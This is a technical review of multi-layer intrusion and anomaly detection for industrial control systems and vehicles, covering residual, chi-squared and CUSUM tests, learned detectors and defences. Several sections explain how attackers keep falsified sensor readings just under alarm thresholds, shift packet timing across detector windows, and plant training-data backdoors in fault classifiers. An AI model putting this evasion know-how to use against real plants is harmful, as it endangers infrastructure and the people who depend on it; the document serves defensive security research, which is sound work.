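# Multi-layer defences for intrusion and anomaly detection in cyber-physical systems: how the layers combine and where they fail

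## The plant, the layers and the attacker

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a water plant or a vehicle, that networked computers measure and control. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard names for the main parts of an industrial system. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are rugged computers that open valves and start pumps. Operators watch the process on screens called human–machine interfaces, and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from the whole site. An intruder can steal or falsify information, as in an office network, but can also flood a building or ruin a pump.

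Researchers and plant owners therefore stack defences, typically in three layers. A detector looks for signs of attack in the readings and commands. A defensive learning layer is a learned component that protects the detector by training it to withstand manipulated inputs, cleaning its inputs, or choosing among several models. When the plant can no longer rely on its normal control, a fallback switches it to simpler control or estimated readings, shuts it down, or hands control to a human operator.

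### A tank with one sensor

The example plant is a water tank with a cross-section of 1 square metre. Its normal level is 0.5 m and it overflows at 1.0 m. One sensor measures the level, one valve admits water, and a programmable controller reads the sensor and sets the valve. The level can rise by at most 1 mm per second, which is a net gain of one litre per second. From the normal level, the tank therefore takes at least 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes, to overflow. To prevent an overflow, defenders must notice the attack, decide what to do and close the valve within that time.

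The tank also obeys a simple law, which gives the defender something to check. With one time step per second,

next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) / cross-section,

where the flows are in cubic metres per second. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used this balance to guard a real tank in a water-treatment testbed. Anyone who knows the flows can predict the next reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual, and a large residual means that something is wrong with the sensor, the valve, the controller or the prediction itself.

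Real plants are much bigger. Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a working water facility in the United States whose network had more than 100 controllers, some storing over a thousand values. Few processes of that size have a balance equation as simple as the tank's.

### One reading on its way through the stack

Suppose the last reading was 0.500 m and the valve stands fully open. A new reading arrives: 0.509 m.

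In many designs the defensive learning layer handles the reading first. A gate, the test that decides which inputs go to which layer, may send the reading straight to the detector or pass it first through purification, a model meant to remove adversarial changes. Suppose the gate sends this reading straight to the detector. The detector adds one second's inflow to the previous reading and predicts 0.501 m, which leaves a residual of 8 mm. If the engineers set the threshold at 5 mm, the detector correctly flags the reading, because the water level in this tank cannot rise 9 mm in a second.

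Where a plant runs several detectors, an alarm rule combines their flags to decide whether to raise an alarm. An any-alarm rule (a logical OR) requires a flag from at least one detector, while an all-alarm rule (a logical AND) requires flags from all of them. Once the rule is satisfied, the fallback can take over and close the valve.

Such detectors can be connected in two basic ways, in parallel or in sequence. In parallel, each detector receives every reading and the alarm rule determines the outcome. In sequence, the second detector receives only the readings that the first passes on, which saves computing. The pair follows an all-alarm rule if the second detector checks only readings the first has flagged, to weed out false alarms, and an any-alarm rule if it checks only readings the first has let pass. A diagram that shows only the order of the detectors therefore doesn't show which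 rule they follow.

The alarm then needs a response. An operator may see it on a screen, telephone a colleague and shut the valve by hand, or the controller may shut the valve automatically. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, a paper on guarding nuclear sites, argues that layers that detect an intruder and layers that delay one are not independent, since both are useful only if there is a response. Even a perfect detector cannot protect the tank if nobody reads its alarms within 500 seconds.

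### Detection, misses and false alarms

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its miss rate is the share that do not. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless time windows, or harmless messages, that raise an alarm. Lowering the tank's threshold from 5 mm to 2 mm would catch smaller manipulations, but ripples on the water would set off more false alarms.

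A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If a detector decides once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the seconds without an attack, it produces about 86 false alarms a day. If a real attack comes once a year, operators face about 31,500 false alarms for each true one. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to report the expected time between false alarms, here about 17 minutes, because an operator can judge it at once.

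*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility, measuring detection at a false alarm budget set in advance. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, but how often a detector raised alarms on one did not predict how often it would on the other. A simulator may therefore help an engineer choose a detector, but the number of alarms in the control room must still be measured on site.

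### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

Urbina and colleagues distinguish three points of attack in a control loop. An attacker may falsify the sensor's reading, so that the controller receives the wrong tank level; take over the valve, so that it no longer follows commands; or take over the controller, so that it issues commands its proper program never would. An attacker who controls network messages can produce the first two effects without touching any device, by altering readings or commands in transit. In larger plants, an attacker often controls only some of the sensors, and a defender can compare readings from the uncompromised sensors with the rest. That comparison isn't possible in the tank because it has only one sensor.

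Learned detectors give attackers another target, their training data. Labelled attacks are scarce, as *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes, so many detectors learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. An attacker who can insert manipulated records into the training data can widen the range of behaviour that the detector treats as normal. Kim and colleagues call this poisoning. They use "evasion" for manipulating a trained model's inputs without changing the model, and "extraction" for querying the model repeatedly to infer how it decides. Evasion uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a learned model misjudge them.

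An attacker's knowledge of the defences matters as much as its access. A static attacker does not take the defences into account, while an adaptive attacker knows them and designs the attack against all of them together. To make the tank overflow, a static attacker might suddenly report a level of 0.2 m so that the controller opens the valve. The residual is then about 300 mm, which triggers the alarm immediately. An adaptive attacker knows that the alarm threshold is 5 mm and reports a constant level just below 0.5 m. Each second the detector predicts a rise of 1 mm and sees none, so the residual stays at 1 mm. The detector never raises an alarm, and the tank overflows after about 500 seconds.

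Research on image classifiers settled the terms of such tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to learn of the change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that defending against a naive attacker is not hard, and that results against one serve only as a sanity check. It adds that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence, so if a paper reports similar results for both, its adaptive attack was probably weak.

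### Harm in litres and minutes

The detection rate is zero by definition for an attacker who always stays below the threshold, so it cannot show which of two detectors is better against him. Urbina and colleagues instead propose measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time, set against the expected time between false alarms.

In one stage of the testbed, acid dosing controls the pH of the water, and a pH below 5 damages membranes, pipes and sensor probes. In the first round of experiments, a simple linear model with a suitable statistical test detected every attack. The team then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold. The attacker now took the pH below 5 without raising an alarm, in less than three minutes against a linear model. The attack also succeeded against the best of the team's nonlinear models, but it took more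 than five minutes, which gave the operators over two minutes more.

The usefulness of a detection also depends on when it comes. Suppose the tank's alarm sounds 400 seconds into an attack and the operator needs three minutes to close the valve. Most scoring schemes record a success, although up to 80 litres spill. An undetected attack that raises the level by 10 cm and then stops counts as a miss, although it does no harm. *BALLAST* (2026), a paper on defending industrial control systems, cites a review by Yin and Varga for the term "resilience latency", the window within which a countermeasure must act to prevent physical damage. Yin and Varga judge that most learned detectors are tuned for accuracy or speed of classification, without regard to that window. For the tank, the window is 500 seconds minus the time the valve takes to close.

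### SWaT and WADI

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from two datasets recorded on testbeds at iTrust, a research centre of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working six-stage treatment plant that produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017), Goh, Adepu and colleagues describe running the plant continuously for 11 days, logging every sensor and actuator once a second, and attacking it during the last four days. WADI (Water Distribution) is a neighbouring testbed that can take in SWaT's treated water. The figures below come from the 2017 paper, iTrust's descriptions *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* and *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), which gives the attack shares.

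| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | 51 | 123 |
| Days of normal operation | 7 | 14 |
| Days with attacks | 4 | 2 |
| Number of attacks | 36 (Goh and colleagues) or 41 (iTrust) | 15 |
| Attack records, as a share of the test data | 12.14% | 5.78% |

One SWaT attack closely resembles the tank example. The team held a tank's reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes, with the outgoing pump off, to make the tank overflow. The readings then took nearly two hours to settle.

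*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, calls SWaT a de facto standard. Shared data let researchers compare detectors, but the scores need careful reading. Attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, so if a score counts correctly classified seconds, one hour-long attack weighs as much as six ten-minute ones, and a detector can miss several short attacks with little effect on its score. Attacks also fill a far larger share of the test data than they would of an ordinary week in a plant, which makes a detector prone to false alarms look better than it would in normal operation. Finally, the attacks date from 2015 and can't adapt to a new detector, so replaying them tests it only against a static attacker, however ingenious they were. A stronger test requires new attacks designed with that detector in mind.

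### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The idea of stacking defences is much older than learned detectors. In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who breached the front line could not break through. In the Second World War, the engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense": sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, trained operators, and a "last ditch" device that would shut the reactor down by destroying it. A 1957 report by the US Atomic Energy Commission, quoted by the NRC (2016), held that even a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The term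 "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) observe in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that its meaning has changed since then.

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels of defence: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it, containing accidents with dedicated safety systems, managing severe accidents, and responding off site. Each level is used when the one before it fails. The independence of the levels is "a key element", because a failure at one level should not spread to the next. Fires, floods and earthquakes get special attention because one such event can start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

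The best-known picture of layered defences is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) argues that disasters in well-defended systems need several causes at once, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Together these causes open a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people at work. Others come from latent conditions, such as a design flaw or an untrustworthy alarm, which may lie dormant for years. Harm normally follows only when holes in many slices momentarily line up.

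This picture is reassuring only if the holes line up no more often than they would by chance. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, the pair misses one in a hundred when the misses are independent and one in ten when both miss the same attacks. Two detectors on the tank share its only sensor, so a false reading reaches both. An adaptive attacker makes the condition harder to meet by looking for a path through all the layers. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the metaphor, notes that the metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action.

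Adding layers can also create new weaknesses. Reason warned in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. On the tank, a purification model that pulls odd readings back towards normal might erase the residual that the detector needs. A fallback that closes the valve at every alarm prevents floods, but it also lets anyone who can provoke false alarms cut off the water. The strength of a defence therefore depends less on the number of layers than on whether each one lowers the chance of harm or moves the failure somewhere else.

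## The detection layer: physical predictions and learned models of normal behaviour

A detector compares the plant's behaviour with a description of normal operation. Engineers can base that description on any of three sources, each of which leaves a different gap for an attacker: the usual pattern of network messages, the physical laws of the process, or recordings of the plant at work, in which a learned model finds regularities that nobody wrote down.

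### Watching the traffic

A network-traffic detector examines the messages that carry the readings without interpreting the readings themselves. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) uses a typical design. Software sorts packets into flows, each consisting of all the traffic between one pair of addresses and ports under one protocol, and cuts each flow into two-second windows. For each window, it computes the number of packets, total bytes, duration, and the average and spread of the gaps between packets. A classifier trained on labelled traffic then marks the window as harmless or malicious.

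Detectors that learn the normal pattern of network traffic can catch floods, scans and many kinds of malware, because these change its volume or rhythm. Older systems look for the signatures of known attacks instead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, consider those systems ineffective for industrial plants because there are so few known attacks to learn from. Neither kind detects an attacker who has swapped a tank's level sensor for a malicious one, because the false readings arrive on time, in well-formed packets of the usual size.

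Attackers can also exploit the windows themselves. Ennaji and colleagues built the Phantom State Attack, which changes the timing of packets but not their contents or order, so that some fall on the other side of a window boundary. The classifier then receives numbers for a "phantom" state of the traffic. The attacker must be able to control when its own packets are sent, for instance from a compromised device on the local network, and know roughly how long the windows are. It doesn't need to query the detector or have a recording of normal traffic.

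The team tested the attack on two public datasets of industrial network traffic, ToN-IoT and DataSense, with 14 categories of malicious traffic and three types of classifier. The results varied widely. For slow attacks in DataSense that tie up a server's connections, the classifiers missed 79% to 96% of the windows they had previously flagged. For ransomware in ToN-IoT, the figure was 41% for a neural network and about 6% for the two tree-based classifiers. For scanning, password attacks and floods in ToN-IoT, it was below 2%. The headline figure partly overstates the attack's success because it counts a window that loses all its packets, and so produces no record, as an evasion, even though those packets still appear in an adjacent window.

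Larger timing shifts work better but are easier to detect. With shifts capped at a tenth of a second, about 9% of packets changed windows, and four monitors for unusual timing together let through 84% of the attack traffic in the category tested most fully. With a cap of one second, 78% of packets changed windows, and the monitors let through only 34%. Ennaji and colleagues argue that retraining the classifier may not fix the problem, because the fault lies in how the software divides time into windows before the classifier receives any data.

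### Residuals and the chi-squared test

Physics-based detectors check the readings themselves. At each time step k they compute the residual

r(k) = reading(k) − predicted reading(k).

For the tank, the prediction comes from the water balance. In a plant with many sensors, it usually comes from a state estimator such as a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the whole process. It uses a physical model to project the estimate one step ahead, compares the projection with the new readings, and moves the estimate part of the way towards them. This correction keeps the estimate from drifting, but it also lets a false reading shift the estimate. If the error in the reading grows slowly enough, the estimate follows it and the residual stays small.

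Residuals in millimetres, litres and degrees can't simply be added up. The chi-squared test puts them on one scale:

g(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k), with an alarm when g(k) > η.

Here r(k) is the list of all residuals, η is the threshold, and Σ is the residuals' covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies in normal operation and which ones vary together. With a single sensor, g is the residual divided by its standard deviation, then squared. If the noise follows a bell curve, g follows the chi-squared distribution, its average equals the number of sensors, and an engineer can look up the threshold for any desired false alarm rate. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) note that real sensor data often contain more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and instead set the threshold from a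 percentile of attack-free recordings.

Suppose the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm in calm water. A false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at g = 6.6, or a residual of about 0.52 mm. The attacker of the previous section, who froze the reported level while the water rose 1 mm per second, now produces g = 25 and sets off the alarm at once. But if the detector checks the residual every second, a 1% rate means a false alarm about every 100 seconds. To reduce this to one a day, the engineer must raise the threshold to about 0.88 mm. An attacker who stays just below that threshold can fill the tank in 570 seconds, hardly longer than with no detector. These figures assume calm water, without the ripples that justified the original threshold of 5 mm.

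### Adding up small residuals

The chi-squared test forgets each residual as soon as it has judged it. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − d), with an alarm when S(k) exceeds a threshold.

At each step, the test subtracts the allowance d from the error and adds the result to the total. An error smaller than d therefore lowers the total, though never below zero. A single small error has little effect, but a modest error that stays above d eventually sets off the alarm.

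If the tank's allowance is 0.2 mm and the threshold is 5 mm, false alarms are very rare in calm water, because the average residual is 0.16 mm in size and the total tends to fall back towards zero. If the attacker freezes the reading while the water rises 1 mm per second, the total grows by 0.8 mm every second and passes 5 mm in the seventh second.

A patient attacker could instead make the reported level fall a further 0.2 mm below the true level each second. The controller lets in just enough extra water to hold the reported level at 0.5 m, so the true level rises by 0.2 mm per second. The detector's balance equation predicts this rise, but the reading does not change, which leaves a residual of 0.2 mm. Each second the test adds 0.2 to S and subtracts 0.2, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. The tank overflows after 500 mm / 0.2 mm per second = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

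The attacker can't do much better than that. In this tank, the gap between the true and reported levels is the sum of all residuals so far, and the test raises an alarm if that sum exceeds the threshold plus d for every second elapsed. After k seconds, the undetected gap is therefore at most 5 + 0.2k millimetres, so using up the threshold as well gains the attacker 25 seconds.

### Judging a detector by the harm it lets through

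The following table compares the tests on the tank, each against an attacker who knows it and stays just below its limit.

| Test | False alarms in calm water | Fastest hidden rise | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual, threshold 5 mm | Almost none | 1 mm/s (the valve's limit) | 500 s |
| Chi-squared, 1% false alarms | One every 100 s | 0.52 mm/s | 970 s |
| Chi-squared, stricter threshold | One a day | 0.88 mm/s | 570 s |
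| Cumulative sum, d = 0.2 mm | Almost none | 0.2 mm/s | 2,500 s |

All four tests miss this attacker, but the last gives operators five times as long as the first to notice the attack by other means. The measure of hidden damage that Urbina and colleagues proposed captures this difference. They observe that an attacker in a plant can tune the damage along a continuous scale, whereas an attack on an office network mostly either succeeds or fails. They also found that many published detection schemes did not limit what such an attacker could do. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, a poster on the same work by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), plots this measure separately for tests that remember past residuals and tests that don't. An engineer can then choose a threshold based on how many false alarms the control room will tolerate and how much hidden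 deviation the plant can survive.

If the allowance were set below 0.16 mm, the ordinary residuals of calm water would add up until they set off an alarm with no attacker present. A flow meter that is wrong by a tenth of a litre per second adds a steady 0.1 mm to the residual. The time a residual test gives defenders therefore depends on sensor noise and model accuracy, and a better flow meter may protect the tank more than a more sophisticated test would.

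The damage from a small constant bias also depends on the plant. For linear systems with a Kalman filter, ud din and colleagues prove that it depends on how much of a disturbance carries over from one time step to the next. If 90% carries over, as in a room that slowly loses heat, the accumulated error levels off at nine times the bias per step. If all of it carries over, as in a tank that keeps whatever water it receives, the error grows for as long as the attack lasts, while the shift in the chi-squared statistic stays small and constant. In an unstable process the error would grow faster still, but the false readings would have to grow with it, which would expose the attack. Slow attacks are therefore most dangerous in systems that accumulate every small disturbance, such as tanks and vehicle positions.

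### Learning what normal looks like

When no balance equation is available, researchers train a model on recordings of normal operation. Some models predict the next readings from the last few. Others, called autoencoders, compress all the readings through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them. Because the narrow layer prevents simple copying, the reconstruction depends on regularities such as "when this pump runs, that flow rises", and it is accurate for normal readings but poor for abnormal ones.

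The rebuilding error plays the part of the residual. In the detector that Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, later attacked, the score is the average squared error over all n sensors,

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n,

where dᵢ is the difference between sensor i's reading and its rebuilt value. The threshold is the level that 99.5% of the training data stay below, and the detector averages scores over a short period to smooth out false alarms.

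In one version of their method, Kravchik and Shabtai divide each sensor's error by the largest error that sensor showed in training, take the maximum over all sensors, and raise an alarm if that maximum stays high for a set time. One sensor with unusually large errors is therefore enough to trigger an alarm, even if its errors could be lost in an average over 82 sensors.

Kravchik and Shabtai also give some idea of how much the learning contributes by comparing two kinds of neural network with principal component analysis, a much older method that finds only linear relations. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. On SWaT, principal component analysis scored 0.88, slightly ahead of a convolutional network at 0.87 and an autoencoder at 0.84, probably because many relations in that plant are linear. On WADI the order reversed, and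 the autoencoder scored 0.75, the convolutional network 0.71 and principal component analysis 0.68. They advise trying the simple method first. They also recommend running both kinds of network side by side, which helps only as far as the two miss different attacks.

These scores somewhat overstate how well detection would work in a real plant. Many SWaT sensors behaved differently in the test days than in the training days, which would have caused frequent false alarms. The authors removed these sensors after comparing the two recordings, and they got better results on SWaT by scaling the errors with statistics from the test data. A plant owner can't do either in advance, because both require data that don't exist yet. The owner can update the statistics as new data come in, which the authors describe as common practice, but an attacker who acts slowly can then influence what counts as normal.

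Slow drifts are hard to detect with models that predict from the recent past, because each new reading follows plausibly from the last. Kravchik and Shabtai converted the signals into frequencies, where slow changes stand out more and short ones less. An autoencoder working on these frequencies scored 0.87 on SWaT. The method needs a plant with a regular cycle, so it didn't suit WADI, where consumer demand changed from hour to hour.

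### When evasion works and when it costs the attacker

Two studies from 2019 seem to contradict each other. Erba and colleagues (final version 2020) hid attacks from learned detectors by altering a few readings. But Kravchik and Shabtai found that readings altered to evade their detector no longer did what the attacker wanted.

Erba and colleagues used recordings from WADI, with 82 sensors, and from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43. They measured recall, here the share of attack time steps that the detector flagged. Their first attacker knew the detector completely and repeatedly adjusted whichever reading had the largest error until the score fell below the threshold. The second attacker knew only that the plant used a learned detector. This attacker recorded normal traffic, trained an autoencoder on it, and used the autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal. A third replayed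 old readings. Recall on WADI was 0.68 when the attacks were not concealed.

| WADI readings under the attacker's control | Full knowledge | Own autoencoder | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 82, chosen to suit the attacker | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 30 of 82, chosen to suit the attacker | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Those reported by one controller | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

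The fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker controlled four sensors is the study's best-known result, but it is a best case for the attacker, who knew the detector and could choose the four. The result for a single controller is more worrying, because an intruder who breaks into one substation gets its sensors without choosing them, and recall was just as low. A few readings are probably enough because the detector averages across sensors, and if an attack disturbs only a few of them, most of the score comes from those few.

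When the replay covered only 30 sensors, the detector flagged more of the attack than before, because the replayed readings conflicted with the live ones. Incomplete replay also failed against Kravchik and Shabtai's networks, which found all seven attacks in a BATADAL test set because related sensors still showed the disturbance.

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the live WADI testbed and repeated five of the dataset's manipulations, of which it caught four. It caught none when the team altered the readings sent to it, this time with all sensors available. The method based on the attacker's own autoencoder needed about five milliseconds per step.

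Kravchik and Shabtai tested whether an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could hide 18 SWaT attacks that relied on falsified sensor readings. In one of them, a falsely high water level makes the controller drain a tank too far. When the model covered only that level sensor, they found false readings that kept the reported level high and matched the model's prediction, so the attack succeeded undetected. After they added one more signal to the model, the undetectable readings they found no longer caused the tank to run low. Other attacks were at least as hard to hide, and every attempt failed when the researchers limited how far readings could change.

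The main difference is where the false reading goes. Erba's attacker alters only the copy that travels to the supervisory system and the detector. The physical attack proceeds separately, through a valve or pump, so the false readings only have to look normal. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker sends one false reading to both the controller and the detector. That reading has to be wrong enough to mislead the controller but plausible enough to pass the detector, which becomes harder as the detector checks more related signals.

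Which attacker is more realistic depends on the plant, though Kravchik and Shabtai say theirs is. They note that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, sent harmful commands to the machines and replayed healthy readings to the supervisors, which is much closer to Erba's attacker. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker better fits a plant whose sensors are scattered over a wide area and wired to a well-guarded controller. A defender can influence which case applies by feeding the detector from the same point as the controller, or by authenticating the sensor signals. Erba and colleagues accept that authentication would stop their attack, with drawbacks for normal operation. Neither step helps if the intruder controls the computer that runs the detector.

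Even in the favourable case, an attacker who evades detection can still do harm. In the drifting tank example, the controller and detector receive the same false reading, as in Kravchik and Shabtai's arrangement, and the tank still overflows, though the detector delays this by 2,000 seconds. Kravchik and Shabtai searched only for variations on recorded attacks, had no plant on which to test the results, and acknowledge that other attacks might be easier to hide. Their result is therefore good evidence that checking related signals together makes an attacker's work harder, but weak evidence that it makes hidden harm impossible. Zizzo and colleagues, whose study Ennaji and colleagues cite, did hide real attacks on SWaT from a learned detector, using false values in an average of 2.87 out of 12 monitored sensors.

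### Attacks generated from recordings of normal driving

By 2026, an attacker no longer needed to know how the detector worked or what physical model described the vehicle. Ud din and colleagues assume an attacker who can listen to a vehicle's internal network for a long time and later overwrite one sensor's messages, which is possible because many vehicle networks don't authenticate messages. They trained a neural network only on recordings of normal driving to generate false readings that push the vehicle off course while keeping the residual within its usual range.

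The first experiment falsified the sideways-position readings of a simulated electric car changing lanes at about 20 km/h. The car strayed up to 2.51 m and spent 3.4 seconds outside its lane corridor. During the attack the chi-squared test raised alarms in 0.7% of time steps, fewer than the 0.9% in normal driving. On a test bench that coupled a truck simulator to real network hardware, a similar attack shifted the simulated truck's speed under cruise control by nearly 8 km/h from normal.

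The authors then ran five published learned detectors on the simulated car's data, each set to a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | What it monitors | Attack samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CANet | The falsified channel only | 0.1% |
| INDRA | The falsified channel only | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | Several channels together | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | Several channels together | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | Several channels together | 27.9% |

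The paper's abstract counts all five as evaded. That is clearly right for the first two, which flagged the attack less often than normal driving, but it overstates the result for the other three. The percentages count individual samples, not whole attacks. If a detector flags a quarter of the samples during an attack and one in a hundred otherwise, anyone who counts flags over a few seconds could clearly see the attack. However, two of those three detectors had been trained on labelled examples of this attack, which no defender can count on having.

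The three detectors probably succeeded as far as they did because the car was actually moving. The attacker can falsify the position sensor, but heading and turning rate still reflect the vehicle's real motion, and the discrepancy grows with the harm. This fits Kravchik and Shabtai's second signal. The residuals were also smaller during the attack than in normal driving, with the chi-squared statistic averaging 2.2 rather than 3.0. The tests in the study raise an alarm only for large values. A test that also looked for a long run of unusually small values might have detected the attack, though the attacker could presumably add noise to evade it.

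### Backdoors planted in training

The attacks so far leave the detector intact. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes attacks that corrupt it before it goes into service. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through the training data, that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

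The data come from a simulation of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network for electricity distribution, with faults that push the voltage too high or too low. Unlike the reconstruction detectors above, the model is a classifier that matches snapshots of the grid with short written descriptions of its condition. The attacker can alter some of the training data, takes part in the training to some degree, and controls a few devices on the grid once the model is in use. A second model, trained alongside the classifier, learns to add triggers that change the readings as little as possible.

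On clean data, the backdoored model was 84% accurate, against 87% for an untouched one. An owner who tested it before installation would probably attribute the gap to ordinary variation between training runs. When triggers were present, the model tended to classify faults as normal operation, and did so more reliably as the share of manipulated training samples rose from 10% to 40%. These results appear in charts, without a single overall success rate.

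This attack is more demanding than the vehicle study's, because the attacker must control ten per cent of the training data, which is a lot, and reach the plant twice, once during training and again to insert the trigger. But it avoids the obstacle that limited Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker. False readings no longer have to agree with a model of normal operation, because the attacker has trained the model to accept them. A physical balance equation isn't trained, so it can't be compromised this way, but an attacker who tampers with the recordings used to set its threshold can still make it tolerate larger discrepancies.

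## The defensive learning layer: robust training, cleaned inputs and gates

Small changes to a few readings can hide an intrusion from a learned detector. The defensive learning layer is meant to prevent this, but most of its methods make the detector less accurate when nobody is attacking. The gate is intended to avoid that loss of accuracy.

### Training on manipulated readings

Ordinary training searches for the settings with which a detector makes the smallest errors on recorded data. Adversarial training searches for the settings with which it makes the smallest errors after an attacker has changed every input in the most damaging way allowed:

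min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a window of readings, y is the correct answer, and f_θ is the detector with settings θ. The loss ℓ grows as the detector's answer gets worse. The attacker adds δ to the readings, changing each one by at most ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the δ that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimum, the engineer chooses the θ that makes this worst-case loss as small as possible.

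Engineers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so they approximate it with a known attack method. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) estimates the worst change in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many small steps. This training doesn't change the detector's inputs or running speed, but it takes longer than standard training and lowers accuracy on clean data.

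Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, measured that loss of accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a test case. Their neural networks take 32 consecutive readings from each of 52 sensors and identify which of 28 faults, if any, is present. The attacker may shift each reading by up to 0.3 of that sensor's standard deviation, but a shift of just 0.015 standard deviations, computed with FGSM, cut one network's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.57. An attacker who knew only the network's inputs and outputs, and used them to train a copy, cut it to 0.62.

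The team then trained the network on equal amounts of clean and manipulated data. Training on FGSM changes of a single size, 0.1, left accuracy on clean data at 0.90 but gave no protection against changes of 0.05 or 0.2. Training on PGD changes of many sizes kept accuracy above 0.7 against every attack in the study but lowered accuracy on clean data to 0.77. A plant using that network would get 23% of its ordinary diagnoses wrong all year, instead of 10%, even if it were under attack for only an hour.

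### Cleaning the readings

Purification leaves the detector alone and changes its input. The usual tool is a denoising autoencoder. Like the autoencoders of the previous section, it compresses the readings and rebuilds them, but engineers train it with corrupted readings as input and the originals as the target:

minimise ‖g(x + noise) − x‖₁,

where g is the autoencoder and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. A window of readings goes in, a window of the same shape comes out, and the detector judges the rebuilt version. The compression removes useful detail along with the manipulation. On the Tennessee Eastman process, accuracy on clean data fell to 0.75, or to 0.77 when Pozdnyakov and colleagues retrained the network on rebuilt data.

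Diffusion models purify an input by adding random noise, which masks the attacker's change, and then removing the noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), a study of images, found that running time grows in proportion to the amount of noise the model has to remove. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found that models with more steps recovered more accuracy under attack, but it lists the computation required as a main obstacle to using them on live traffic.

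Simpler filters need no training. Smoothing replaces each reading with the average or median of its neighbours, and quantisation rounds it to one of a few fixed levels. Smoothing also blurs genuine jumps. In the tank example, averaging the last three readings spreads the 8 mm residual from the first section across three readings, leaving residuals of about 2.7 mm, all below the 5 mm threshold.

Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, tried such filters on records from electric-vehicle charging stations. Under one attack method, five detectors had average F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.82 on the unfiltered records. Smoothing the records over three seconds lowered these averages to between 0.28 and 0.33. Neighbouring records probably describe different charging sessions, so averaging them mixes data from unrelated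 customers. The team also seems not to have retrained the detectors on filtered data, whereas Pozdnyakov and colleagues did.

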